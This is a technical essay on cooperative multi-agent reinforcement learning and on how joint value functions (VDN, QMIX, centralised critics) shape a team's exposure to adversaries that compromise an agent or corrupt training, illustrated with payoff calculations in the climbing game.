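# Adversaries and the joint value function in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

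## Cooperative teams, joint value functions and the adversaries they face

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to increase one shared reward. Proposed uses include fleets of self-driving cars, traffic signals and swarms of robots. Each agent usually perceives only part of its surroundings while it works. However, developers mostly train the team in a simulator, where they can give the learning algorithm every agent's observations and actions and the true state of the world. The algorithm uses this information to learn an estimate of the reward that the whole team can still expect. This estimate, called the joint value function, helps the agents learn to act together. It can also help an adversary who controls one agent, one sensor or a portion of the training data.

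### A cooperative task with partial observation

The standard formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) illustrates it with the Dec-Tiger problem, in which two agents face two doors and a tiger is behind one of them. At each step, an agent can either open a door or listen for a noisy hint about the tiger's position. Neither agent hears the other's hints, and the team receives a single reward that depends on what both agents do. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left ten times in a row has much better grounds for opening the right-hand door than one that has heard it there once. A good policy therefore depends on the agent's whole history, not just its latest observation.

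A Dec-POMDP writes this down with the following parts:

- a set of n agents, and a set of states s (tiger on the left, tiger on the right);
- for each agent i, a set of actions a_i (listen, open left, open right) and a set of possible observations;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what each agent then perceives;
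- a reward R(s, a_1, …, a_n), one number for the whole team;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, or else a fixed number of steps.

A solution is one policy per agent, π_i(a_i | h_i), where h_i is the agent's own history of actions and observations. The problem is cooperative because the agents share a reward, and decentralised because each agent acts only on its own history. Finding an exact solution is infeasible in nearly all realistic cases because the worst-case difficulty grows roughly doubly exponentially, far faster than for a single agent that can observe the full state. Practical methods therefore approximate the solution with neural networks.

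### Why developers centralise the training

One approach treats the team as a single large agent. The number of joint actions then grows exponentially with team size, and the agents must communicate constantly once deployed. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that this approach failed even on fairly simple two-player tasks, because one agent often became "lazy". Their example is a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots tend to lower the team's reward, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

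The opposite approach lets each agent learn alone from the team reward. Each learner then faces an environment that keeps changing, because its teammates are learning too. It also receives rewards and penalties for teammates' actions that it cannot see. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) showed that, in a simple game with two actions per agent, the chance of a learning step in the right direction shrinks exponentially as the team grows. Both failures involve credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action earned or lost the shared reward.

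Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is the usual compromise. The algorithm may use any information during training, provided that each agent can later act on its own history. Lowe and colleagues give the main reason why this helps. Once the value function takes all the actions as inputs, changes in teammates' policies no longer alter the dynamics that it has to model:

P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_n, π_1, …, π_n) = P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_n)

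Amato traces centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody has defined it formally. It is now the dominant approach. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it widely adopted and says that teams trained this way can lose much of their performance under attack.

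The contribution of the centralised critic is less clear than its popularity suggests. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proved that an agent's policy has the same expected gradient whether the critic sees all agents' histories or only that agent's. The centralised critic only adds variance. The proof applies to critics that have already learned correct values, and in practice one kind may be easier to learn than the other. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about blaming a team's weaknesses on the joint value function.

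### Four forms of joint value function

**A critic over states and actions.** The algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), gives each agent an actor and a critic. The actor is a network μ_i that chooses an action from the agent's own observation o_i. The critic is a network that exists only to train the actor:

Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n)

Here x holds the observations of all agents and, where available, further information about the state. MADDPG also handles competitive games, which is why every agent has its own critic. In a fully cooperative team one critic can serve everyone, and it becomes Q(s, a_1, …, a_n). To improve agent i, the algorithm computes how Q would change if a_i changed slightly, and shifts the actor's parameters θ_i in the direction that raises Q:

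∇J(θ_i) = E[ ∇μ_i(o_i) · ∂Q_i(x, a_1, …, a_n)/∂a_i ], taken at a_i = μ_i(o_i)

An adversary with the same critic can follow the same slope downhill.

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which appeared at about the same time, uses such a critic for credit assignment. It subtracts from the value of the joint action the average value over everything agent i might have done instead, with the other agents' actions a_−i held fixed:

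A_i = Q(h, a) − Σ π_i(a′_i | h_i) · Q(h, a′_i, a_−i), summed over agent i's alternatives a′_i

When agent i's possible actions differ widely in value, its choice matters a great deal at that moment. An adversary can use this information to choose which agent to attack.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) present MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. Its critic, V(s), estimates the value of a state and takes no actions as input. After each step the algorithm can compare r + γV(s′) with V(s), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. If the sum is larger, the result was better than expected, and the algorithm makes the actions just taken somewhat more likely, with a cap on the size of the change. Because V(s) ranks states, an adversary who has it can tell when the team has much to lose, but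 needs some model of the environment to work out which actions would cause that loss. A critic that takes only the state can also be biased in tasks like Dec-Tiger, where the agents have to gather information.

**A sum.** Value decomposition builds the joint value out of one value per agent. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, simply add:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

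The agents share one team reward. The algorithm adds the outputs of the agents' networks, compares the sum with the team reward, and passes the error back through the addition into each network. Only the sum therefore estimates a return, and the individual outputs are not forecasts of anything in particular.

**A monotone mixer.** QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, replaces the sum with a learned function f_s that depends on the state. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives a compact statement:

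Q_tot = f_s(Q_1, …, Q_n), with ∂f_s/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The condition means that Q_tot never falls when one agent's own value rises. QMIX enforces it by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. Separate networks generate those weights from the state, so the state can influence Q_tot in any way.

A payoff table from Rashid and colleagues shows that a monotone mixer can represent payoffs that a sum cannot. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. B is better for each agent whatever the other does, so a monotone mixer can represent the table. A sum cannot, because switching from A to B adds 1 to the payoff if the other agent chooses A and 7 if it chooses B. If the payoff for two As rises from 0 to 2, A becomes the better reply to A while B remains the better reply to B. QMIX then cannot represent the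 table either, which leads to estimation errors.

### The individual-global-max condition

Value decomposition is useful in deployment because each agent can maximise its own term and the team still arrives at the best joint action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this the individual-global-max condition (IGM):

argmax Q_tot(h, a_1, …, a_n) = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

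Both methods satisfy it, for short reasons:

- *Addition.* Each term contains only one agent's action, so the sum is largest when every term is largest.
- *Monotone mixing.* Take any joint action and switch the agents one by one to their own best actions. No switch lowers any Q_i, so none lowers Q_tot, and the end point is at least as good as every starting point.

Son and colleagues point out that addition and monotonicity are sufficient for IGM but stricter than necessary, and later methods relax them.

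IGM does not account for adversaries, because it constrains only the best joint action and leaves open what agent 1 should do when agent 2 deviates from it. Rashid and colleagues briefly acknowledge that they assume no adversary when they justify deterministic greedy policies for an environment that is "not adversarial". Later work reformulates IGM in terms of worst cases.

Monotonicity also means that Q_tot never rises as agents switch one by one to their own lowest-valued actions, so the combination of those actions has the lowest Q_tot. An adversary can therefore find the joint action with the lowest Q_tot without searching over all joint actions, just as the team can find the one with the highest.

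### What remains after training

Developers normally discard the centralised part once training ends. With MADDPG and MAPPO they keep only the actors, and with QMIX they keep the agents' networks but not the mixer. An adversary who starts attacking at deployment therefore has to steal the joint value function from the developer, rebuild it, or do without it.

How much an adversary can learn about the joint value function, Q_tot, from the agents' networks depends on the method. With VDN, the adversary can recover Q_tot exactly by adding up the networks' outputs. With QMIX, the adversary can't recover the scale of Q_tot but can still see how each agent ranks its own actions. These rankings are enough to find the joint action with the lowest estimated value, because Q_tot never decreases when an agent's individual value increases. The actors of MADDPG and MAPPO reveal much less. They show which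 actions the agent prefers, but little about how much worse the alternatives would be for the team.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) observe in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an adversary needs either the training environment or recorded pairs of observations and actions to build even a stand-in for the *policy*. A stand-in for the value function also requires rewards. One of their attacks needs neither stand-in. It uses only recorded observations, and perturbs them so that the agents' views of the environment no longer agree. On several tasks, it matched or beat attacks built on an imitated policy.

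### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from two families of simulated tasks. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues introduced along with their full account of QMIX, consists of 14 small battles from the game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view, in a team of up to 27, against the game's scripted opponent. The usual score is the share of battles won. The particle environments of Lowe and colleagues are two-dimensional worlds in which a few agents move among landmarks and sometimes send signals. In one task the agents must cover all the landmarks without colliding, and in another a group of slow predators chases a faster prey.

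Yu and colleagues trained teams on SMAC with MAPPO, which uses a joint value function, and with IPPO, whose value function takes only the agent's own observation. The two performed similarly on most maps. MAPPO won 89.1% of battles on 5m_vs_6m and IPPO won 87.5%, while on corridor they won 100% and 98.4%. The largest gap was on the biggest map, 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 93.8% and IPPO 69.5%. On most maps, then, teams with and without a joint value function have similar skill, so attacking both would show how much that function contributes to a team's vulnerability. The comparison would be imperfect, because IPPO agents still share network parameters during training.

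Some maps in the SMAC benchmark do not require observations, a weakness that affects much of the literature on attacks. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the agent's identity and the time step. With MAPPO, these policies did as well as policies with full observations on four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, and the approach failed completely on only four SMAC maps. Since 2s3z can be played without observations, a team that fails there when an adversary disturbs its observations must owe some of its measured fragility to what the policy happened to learn rather than to the task.

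Ellis and colleagues ran a similar test on QMIX's joint value function. They hid every feature except the time step, and a regression still predicted Q_tot with an average error below 12% of its mean on every map except 5m_vs_6m. The time step alone is therefore nearly enough to predict Q_tot during an ordinary battle. The test covers only the normal behaviour of a trained team, so the result may not hold for the value of actions that such a team never takes, which are the ones an attacker cares about. SMACv2, their replacement benchmark, randomises the units and starting positions so that memorised sequences stop working.

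### Kinds of adversary

*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) classifies attacks on reinforcement learning by what the adversary alters: observations, the environment, actions, rewards, or a mixture of these. For teams with centralised training, the classification also needs a category for attacks on what the agents share while they learn.

| What the adversary touches | Usual moment | What happens |
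|---|---|---|
| Observations | Deployment | The agent's own unaltered policy picks a harmful action |
| Actions | Deployment or training | The agent does something its policy did not choose; in the Byzantine case, anything at all |
| Rewards, environment or stored experience | Training | The algorithm fits its values and policies to false data |
| Shared parameters, or values and gradients that agents exchange | Training | One agent's error enters networks that the whole team uses |

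The last row follows from common practice. Yu and colleagues use a single network for all agents of the same type, and Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX can run with a central manager that collects action values from the agents and sends gradients back. A Byzantine agent could send that manager false values. Shared parameters also help an adversary at deployment, because extracting the network from one captured agent reveals the policy of every other agent of that type.

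These categories differ in how much access they demand. An observation attack typically adds a small change δ to what agent i perceives, with no component larger than a budget ε, chosen to make the agent's preferred action as improbable as possible:

minimise π_i(best action | o_i + δ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε in every component

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a fixed number m of agents are compromised, and contrasts this setting with three published attacks that need more access. AMI requires full control of one agent, Wolfpack requires access to the agents that assist the victim, and SAJA changes both observations and actions. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in some training-time attacks the adversary fully controls one of the learners. Most of these adversaries aim to lower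 the team's reward. The attack in the 2026 paper instead raises the team's safety costs while leaving the reward intact, so that it is harder to notice.

The adversary's knowledge matters as much as what it can alter, but the usual labels for that knowledge are imprecise. Andam and colleagues call an attack "white-box" when the adversary knows the learning algorithm and the policy's architecture and weights. The vulnerability analysis uses the same word for an adversary who knows the global state and the victims' algorithm. Neither definition specifies whether the adversary has access to the critic. Andam and colleagues also tabulate eight earlier attacks, four at training time and four at deployment. All eight assume knowledge of observations, actions and rewards, and five also assume knowledge of the policy. The table has no column for the critic, so readers have to check each attack to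 see whether it used the joint value function.

### Three ways to exploit a joint value function

The phrase "exploiting the joint value function" covers three different things, and the case against the joint value function differs between them.

**Exploiting policies that rely on teammates.** The adversary takes over one agent while the others continue with policies they learned with a cooperative teammate. It does not need to read or alter any value function. The critic contributes indirectly because it estimates the value of the team's *current* policies, and so favors actions that succeed only because a teammate reliably does its share. However, an agent that learns independently beside the same teammates also adapts to their reliability, and the theorem of Lyu and colleagues gives no reason to expect it to adapt less, so cooperation itself is a plausible cause of this vulnerability.

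**Reading the value function.** Here the adversary has a copy of Q or V, stolen or rebuilt, and uses it to find the most damaging action, the most important victim or the moment when an attack would do the most harm. The function's contribution is the extra damage compared with an adversary who has the same access to the team but lacks the function. The observation-only attacks of Andam and colleagues suggest that this margin can be small.

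**Corrupting the value function during training.** The connection is most direct here, and VDN shows it in one line. Training minimises the squared difference between a target y, made of the reward and the next estimate, and the sum of the agents' values. The slope of that error is the same for every agent:

∂(y − Σ_j Q_j)² / ∂Q_i = −2 (y − Σ_j Q_j)

If one agent feeds false observations into training, its own term Q_i shifts, the sum shifts with it, and the algorithm adjusts every other agent's network to compensate. QMIX does the same but weights each agent differently. If the agents learned independently, the false observations would enter only that agent's update and would affect the others only through its behaviour. A false *team reward*, however, would mislead independent learners just as surely. Even in this case, then, whether the joint value function is to blame depends on which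 data the adversary falsifies.

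## Why a team trained on a joint value is exposed to one deviating member

An adversary who takes over one agent can do great damage without knowing anything about the team's value function, provided that the other agents' policies depend on that agent doing its job. One line of argument traces this dependence to the joint value function:

1. Training looks for the joint action with the highest value, maximising over all agents' actions together.
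2. In some tasks that joint action is worth a lot only if every agent plays its part.
3. Each agent therefore learns to act as though its teammates will play theirs.
4. If one of them does something else, the team can lose more than that agent contributed.

The argument works for some tasks and algorithms. However, the usual way of training with a centralised critic does not search for the best joint action, and agents with no joint value function also come to rely on their teammates.

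### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that researchers still use to test coordination. Two agents simultaneously choose A, B or C, and the team earns the payoff in the table.

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
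| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team earns the highest joint value, 11, when both agents play A, written (A, A). This is the right choice if both agents are honest.

Now suppose that an adversary controls the column agent with probability p, and that the row agent cannot tell whether this has happened. An honest column agent plays the action the team has settled on, while a compromised one plays whatever is worst given the row agent's action. The expected payoffs of the three plans are:

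- (A, A): 11(1 − p) − 30p = 11 − 41p
- (B, B): 7(1 − p) − 30p = 7 − 37p
- (C, C): 5(1 − p) + 0p = 5 − 5p

A beats C when 6 > 36p, so C is better once p exceeds 1/6. B is never the best plan because it is worse than A for every p below 1.

| Probability of compromise | (A, A) | (B, B) | (C, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 4.0 |

In general, the safe plan is better once p exceeds G/(G + D), where G is the amount by which the risky plan beats the safe one when everyone cooperates, and D is the amount by which it is worse when a teammate deviates. Here the threshold is 6/(6 + 30), or 1/6. An agent that planned only for the worst case (the minimax rule) would play C at any p.

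The threshold also depends on whether the deviating agent is hostile. If the column agent instead malfunctions with probability p and picks an action at random, A yields 11 − 52p/3 on average and C yields 5 − 10p/3, so the row agent should stay with A until p reaches 3/7, or about 43%.

The climbing game also shows that a deviation can lower the payoff by more than the agent contributed. If the column agent plays C while the row agent plays A, the payoff falls from 11 to 0, which is roughly what one would expect if the column agent stopped helping. If it plays B instead, the payoff falls by 41. The losses differ because the value of one agent's action depends on the other's. If the payoff were a sum of one term per agent, a deviating agent could lower it by no more than the range of its own term, and its teammates could not change that loss. In the climbing game, the loss depends on the teammate's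 action, since the worst deviation lowers the payoff by 41 from (A, A) but by only 5 from (C, C).

(A, A) is a bad bet because it risks a penalty of −30 when a safer plan exists. A large reward for cooperation would not be enough to make it one. In Move Box, a task that Lyu and colleagues used, two agents must push a heavy box together, either to a near target worth 10 or to a far one worth 100. If a teammate refuses to push, the box does not move in either case, so the team should aim for the far target however likely a refusal is, leaving aside the extra time it takes to get there.

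### Why a centralised critic can miss the best joint action

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a critic with access to every agent's action did not lead the team to (A, A). They trained teams on the climbing game with centralised critics and with decentralised ones, which estimate the team's return from one agent's history and action. In 50 runs of each method, both kinds of team converged to (C, C), for a payoff of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found (A, A).

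The reason lies in how the critic's values reach the policies. When both kinds of critic are accurate, they satisfy

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

where h and a are the histories and actions of all agents. The decentralised critic averages over whatever the teammates currently do. The centralised critic keeps each combination of actions separate, but agent i's policy update then averages over the same combinations, because agent i chooses only its own action. At the start of training the teammate acts at random, and the row agent's averages are −19/3 for A, −17/3 for B and 5/3 for C. Both updates therefore push it towards C. The centralised critic holds the correct value of 11 for (A, A), but in the average the −30 beside it outweighs it.

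Claus and Boutilier had found a similar result with an older method. Their "joint action learners" kept a value for every pair of actions and counted how often the teammate had chosen each action. These learners did little better than independent learners because they too weighted the joint values by the teammate's observed behaviour. In the climbing game, play began at (C, C). The row agent then learned that B earns 6 against C, the column agent switched to B too, and the team stayed at (B, B) for a payoff of 7.

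A team stuck at (C, C) because of these failures earns less than half of what it could, but it loses at most 5 if a member is compromised. It plays the safe action because its agents learned alongside teammates that were still behaving erratically. This protection is accidental, and further learning can remove it. At (B, B) the team can lose 37 to a compromised agent, so (C, C) is the better plan once p exceeds 1/16.

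This protection does not extend to every game. Claus and Boutilier also devised a penalty game that pays 10 for either of two coordinated choices, 2 for a safe one, and a penalty if the agents mix up the first two. They found that the chance of reaching a best outcome falls as the penalty grows. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set the penalty to −100. MAPPO and MAA2C, which both use a centralised critic over states, still learned to collect the 10. By the formula above, that choice stops being worthwhile at p = 8/108, or about 7%. So some teams with ordinary centralised critics do learn to rely on each other in a risky way.

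### Algorithms that assume cooperative teammates

Some algorithms do maximise the joint value over teammates' actions instead of averaging over them. Pareto-AC, the method of Christianos and colleagues, does this explicitly. When it updates agent i, it replaces the teammates' actual behaviour with the actions that would be best for the team:

a_−i = argmax Q(s, a_i, a_−i), taken over the teammates' actions

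In the climbing game, the row agent's values for A, B and C become 11, 7 and 5, so it learns to play A regardless of how its teammate behaves. Christianos and colleagues state that this loss "ignores" miscoordination with the rest of the team, so reliance on teammates is part of the training objective.

Pareto-AC reached (A, A) in the two-agent climbing game, and so did three other methods that use joint action values:

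- Friends-QL, in which each agent chooses its action on the assumption that its teammates will pick whatever maximises the joint value;
- PACDCG, a version of Pareto-AC that approximates the joint value with terms for pairs of agents;
- QPLEX, a later form of value decomposition.

MAPPO and MAA2C did not. VDN and QMIX also maximise, but over an estimate that may misrepresent the game, which is a separate problem.

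The assumption can make agents persist after failure. In Boulder Push, two agents must push a boulder together, and they receive a reward of −0.1 when one tries it alone. Pareto-AC teams earned negative returns for the first half of training, apparently because they kept trying promising joint actions despite the penalties, but they ended with the highest returns of any method. Such persistence is useful when the teammate is still learning, but with a compromised teammate the agents would only keep incurring the penalty.

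Optimism of this kind can fail even among honest agents. Claus and Boutilier tried a rule that valued each action as if teammates would match it. The rule did poorly in the penalty game, where two choices are equally good and each agent has to guess which one the other will choose. Friends-QL had the same problem in the later experiments and sometimes incurred the −100. Claus and Boutilier got better results by multiplying the optimistic value by the estimated chance that the teammate would match. An agent using that rule would become more cautious as its teammate became less reliable, but only after observing some deviations.

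### Bias, variance and what they imply about adversaries

Although the two kinds of critic give the same update on average, they differ in how much it varies. Lyu and colleagues showed that the extra variance from a centralised critic depends on

Var[ Q(h, a) | h_i, a_i ]

that is, on how much the joint value changes with what the teammates have seen and done. With a random teammate in the climbing game, this variance is about 300 when the row agent plays A and about 6 when it plays C. What makes training noisy is therefore closely related to what an adversary exploits. The two come apart later, though. Once the column agent reliably plays A, the variance drops to zero, while the −30 remains in the payoff table. A developer who watched the variance during training would see the warning sign disappear just as the row agent came to depend on its teammate.

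The choice of critic involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A decentralised critic has to average over teammates it cannot observe, and its estimates go out of date when they change their behaviour, which biases the updates. A centralised critic tends to be less biased because it can learn each combination of actions separately, but the variation between combinations makes the policy updates noisier. Lyu and colleagues found that the two kinds performed similarly on most tasks, including SMAC. The centralised critic was less stable on a few others, and in a task where agents must catch a moving target together, it fell behind when the grid was enlarged from 6×6 to 12×12. For an unfamiliar task, they recommend a critic that takes both the state and all agents' histories. It has the highest variance in theory, but it often did best on complicated tasks because its values were easier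 to learn.

This does not settle whether a centralised critic makes a team more vulnerable. The theorem compares the average updates that accurate critics would give the same team at the same point in training. Over a whole training run, differences in noise and bias can lead teams to learn different habits. In Dec-Tiger, teams with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step, while teams with decentralised critics did better. In Move Box, teams trained with either kind of critic over histories moved the box to the near target, while teams trained with a critic over states alone, which is biased, moved it to the far one. The experiments included no compromised agents, so only measurements under attack can show which of these habits is safer. The theorem also does not cover algorithms such as Pareto-AC and QMIX, which maximise over teammates' actions.

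### Dependence without a joint value function

Agents that learn independently, without a joint value function, can still overfit to their training partners. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) measured this by pairing agents from different training runs. In laser tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, rewards fell by 34.2% on a small map and by up to 71.7% on harder ones. These figures do not measure lost cooperation directly, because laser tag is partly competitive.

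Lanctot and colleagues found no such loss in two other tasks. In one, agents collect apples, each for its own reward. In the other, called pathfind, both agents earn a point when both reach their destinations. A partner from another run can still find its destination, so exchanging partners does little harm. But if a compromised partner stood still, neither agent would earn a point. Exchanging partners therefore shows whether an agent depends on a teammate's particular habits, but not whether it depends on the teammate being competent and willing.

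In some tasks, a compromised member can hurt the team whatever policy the honest agents follow and however they were trained. The version of Dec-Tiger that Lyu and colleagues describe pays 20 if both agents open the safe door and −100 if they open different doors. If the honest agent always opens an agreed door at once, a compromised teammate can open the other. If the honest agent listens first, the teammate can open a door at random while it waits, for an average payoff of −46.

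In the climbing game, an algorithm that maximises the joint value can get a team to (A, A), which independent learners usually fail to reach. But once a team has settled there, an independent learner in the row position values A at 11, C at 0 and B at −30, so it keeps playing A, just as it would with a joint value function.

A joint value function could also help the team leave (A, A). Suppose that p rises to 0.2. Moving to (C, C) would raise the expected payoff from 2.8 to 4, but if the row agent moves to C alone, an honest column agent still plays A and the payoff is 0. Neither agent gains by moving alone until p reaches 11/41, about 27%, although the team would do better at (C, C) once p exceeds 1/6. An independent learner whose partner always plays A never receives the payoff of 5 for (C, C), whereas a joint value function can include it. Training would still have to account for the possibility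 that an agent is compromised.

### Tasks with redundant agents

The argument is weakest where the team can do without any one member. If a job needs m agents and n are available, up to n − m of them can refuse to help without stopping it. In the three-agent foraging task of Christianos and colleagues, agents gather food by lifting it together, which works if their combined level is at least the food's level. Sometimes two agents are enough, and sometimes all three must take part. Pareto-AC earned close to the maximum of 1. MAPPO earned about 0.6, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to its failure on food that needs all three agents. A compromised agent that stayed away would therefore deprive the Pareto-AC team of the reward for this food, which the MAPPO team mostly never earned.

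Spare agents protect the team better against a member that refuses to help than against one that sabotages it. Every failed attempt to lift the food subtracts 0.6 from each agent's reward. If a compromised agent repeatedly tried to lift food too heavy for it alone, the team would lose more reward in two attempts than it would gain from the food. The other agents could limit the damage by gathering the food quickly, which ends the episode, but only if they can lift it without the compromised agent.

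Maximising the joint value can also remove redundancy that the task would allow. Suppose three agents have a large job worth 10, which needs two agents, and a small job worth 1, which needs one. The best joint action puts two agents on the large job and one on the small job, for a total of 11. Putting all three on the large job earns only 10, but the team still earns 10 if one agent refuses to work. If an adversary disables one randomly chosen agent with probability p, the first arrangement earns 11 − 7p on average and the second still earns 10, so the second is better when p exceeds 1/7. A team trained without failures would learn the first arrangement, because during training the third agent adds 1 on the small job and nothing on the large one.

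## Where joint value estimates are wrong

The earlier calculations for the climbing game took the joint values from the payoff table. A trained team has only estimates, which can be wrong because the training data lack some joint actions, the value function cannot fit the true values, or the algorithm inflates its estimates by repeatedly taking the maximum of noisy numbers. An error can mislead the team without misleading an attacker who reads the same function, or the reverse, because the team looks for the best joint action and the attacker looks for the worst. None of the studies below includes an attacker who compromises team members or exploits the value function, so conclusions drawn from them about such attackers are inferences.

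### Joint actions that the team never takes

Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) estimates that covering them all by uniform sampling in a single state takes more than a million samples. Gaps in the data matter because each learning target includes the estimated value of the joint action the team would take next. If the data contain no example of that action, the network has to extrapolate its value. This is hard with discrete actions because the usual encoding does not represent similarities between them.

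Li and colleagues measured how often targets relied on an unrecorded state-action pair in teams that were still collecting new data. The share of such targets soon fell to zero with one agent but remained substantial with more. They also separated the error in the target from the failure to fit the target. The error in the target was larger for both QMIX and a single undivided joint value function, and it hardly shrank during training.

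Data can cover each agent's actions evenly and still miss some joint actions. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) considers two agents that each choose A or B with equal probability. Over four visits to a state, they might play (A, B) twice and (B, A) twice. Each agent has tried both of its actions equally often, but the team has no data on (A, A) or (B, B). The chance that four visits cover all four joint actions is 24/256, or about 9%. Under the proposed remedy, the agents coordinate their sampling to favour joint actions they have tried too rarely.

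Random exploration covers deviations by one agent far better than deviations by several. Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, trained three agents with five actions each on a predator-prey task. By the end of training, each agent picked a random action 5% of the time. At that rate, a particular deviation by one agent alone occurs about once in 110 steps, a particular deviation by two agents together once in 10,000, and one by all three once in a million. The value estimates an attacker uses would therefore be based on some data if it had compromised one agent, but would mostly be extrapolations if it had compromised several.

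Further experience also corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. If the algorithm overestimates a joint action, the agents try it, get a poor result, and the estimate falls. Li and colleagues show that this correction depends on monotone mixing. Without it, a higher target can lower one agent's own value and make the joint action less likely. Agents rarely try an underestimated action, so its estimate is rarely corrected. The lowest estimates, which an attacker would look at first, are therefore the least tested.

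Some methods for offline training, in which the team learns only from a fixed dataset, deliberately underestimate the value of actions missing from the dataset so that the team keeps to familiar behaviour. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these conservative value functions. An attacker who read such a function could not easily tell a harmful action from an untried one.

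### An additive fit to the climbing game

More data does not help if the function cannot take the right shape. Suppose that a VDN team has seen all nine cells of the climbing game equally often. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the sum that fits such data with the smallest squared error. In a given state, agent i's term is

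Q_i(a_i) = E[ y | a_i ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[ y ] + w_i

Here y is the target, the first average is over the teammates' actions in the data, and the w_i are arbitrary constants that sum to zero. The formula assumes that the agents chose their actions independently and that every joint action had nonzero probability.

With two agents, the estimate for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. The row averages for A, B and C are −19/3, −17/3 and 5/3, the column averages are −19/3, −23/3 and 11/3, and the overall average is −31/9. The table gives the estimates, with the true payoffs in brackets.

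| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | −9.2 (11) | −10.6 (−30) | 0.8 (0) |
| **Row agent plays B** | −8.6 (−30) | −9.9 (7) | 1.4 (6) |
| **Row agent plays C** | −1.2 (0) | −2.6 (0) | 8.8 (5) |

These estimates mislead the team because (C, C) appears best at 8.8 but is worth only 5, while (A, A) is estimated at −9.2 although it is worth 11.

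These estimates can also mislead an attacker who controls the column agent. Against row B, the attacker would pick column B, which has the lowest estimate, −9.9. But column B is really worth 7, the most the team can earn in that row, while column A would hurt the team most, at −30. Against row A, column B is the right choice for the attacker, and against row C, columns A and B are equally bad for the team.

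*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) tested richer functions on a six-agent version of the game. The team earns 6 if every agent chooses the first of three actions, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none does. By the formula above, a sum of one term per agent values the best joint action at −1.2. After 100,000 random examples, a sum with one term for every pair of agents ranked and valued that action correctly. A sum with one term for every group of three agents, though more flexible, gave it a large negative value. Castellini and colleagues think this was because a negative value for that action reduced the total error over all 729 joint actions. They warn that a lower total error does not imply better decisions. They also tried a single network with a separate output for each joint action, which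 can represent any values, but it did not learn the correct ones in the time allowed.

### Monotone mixing and the worst deviation

QMIX's mixing function f_s has a similar restriction. Suppose that it is strictly increasing in every Q_i and that its weights depend only on the state. Hold the teammates' actions a_−i fixed and compare two actions b and c of agent i. Because f_s is strictly increasing,

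Q_tot(s, b, a_−i) < Q_tot(s, c, a_−i) exactly when Q_i(h_i, b) < Q_i(h_i, c)

The second inequality does not contain a_−i. Therefore, for every choice of a_−i,

argmin Q_tot(s, a_i, a_−i) = argmin Q_i(h_i, a_i), taken over agent i's actions

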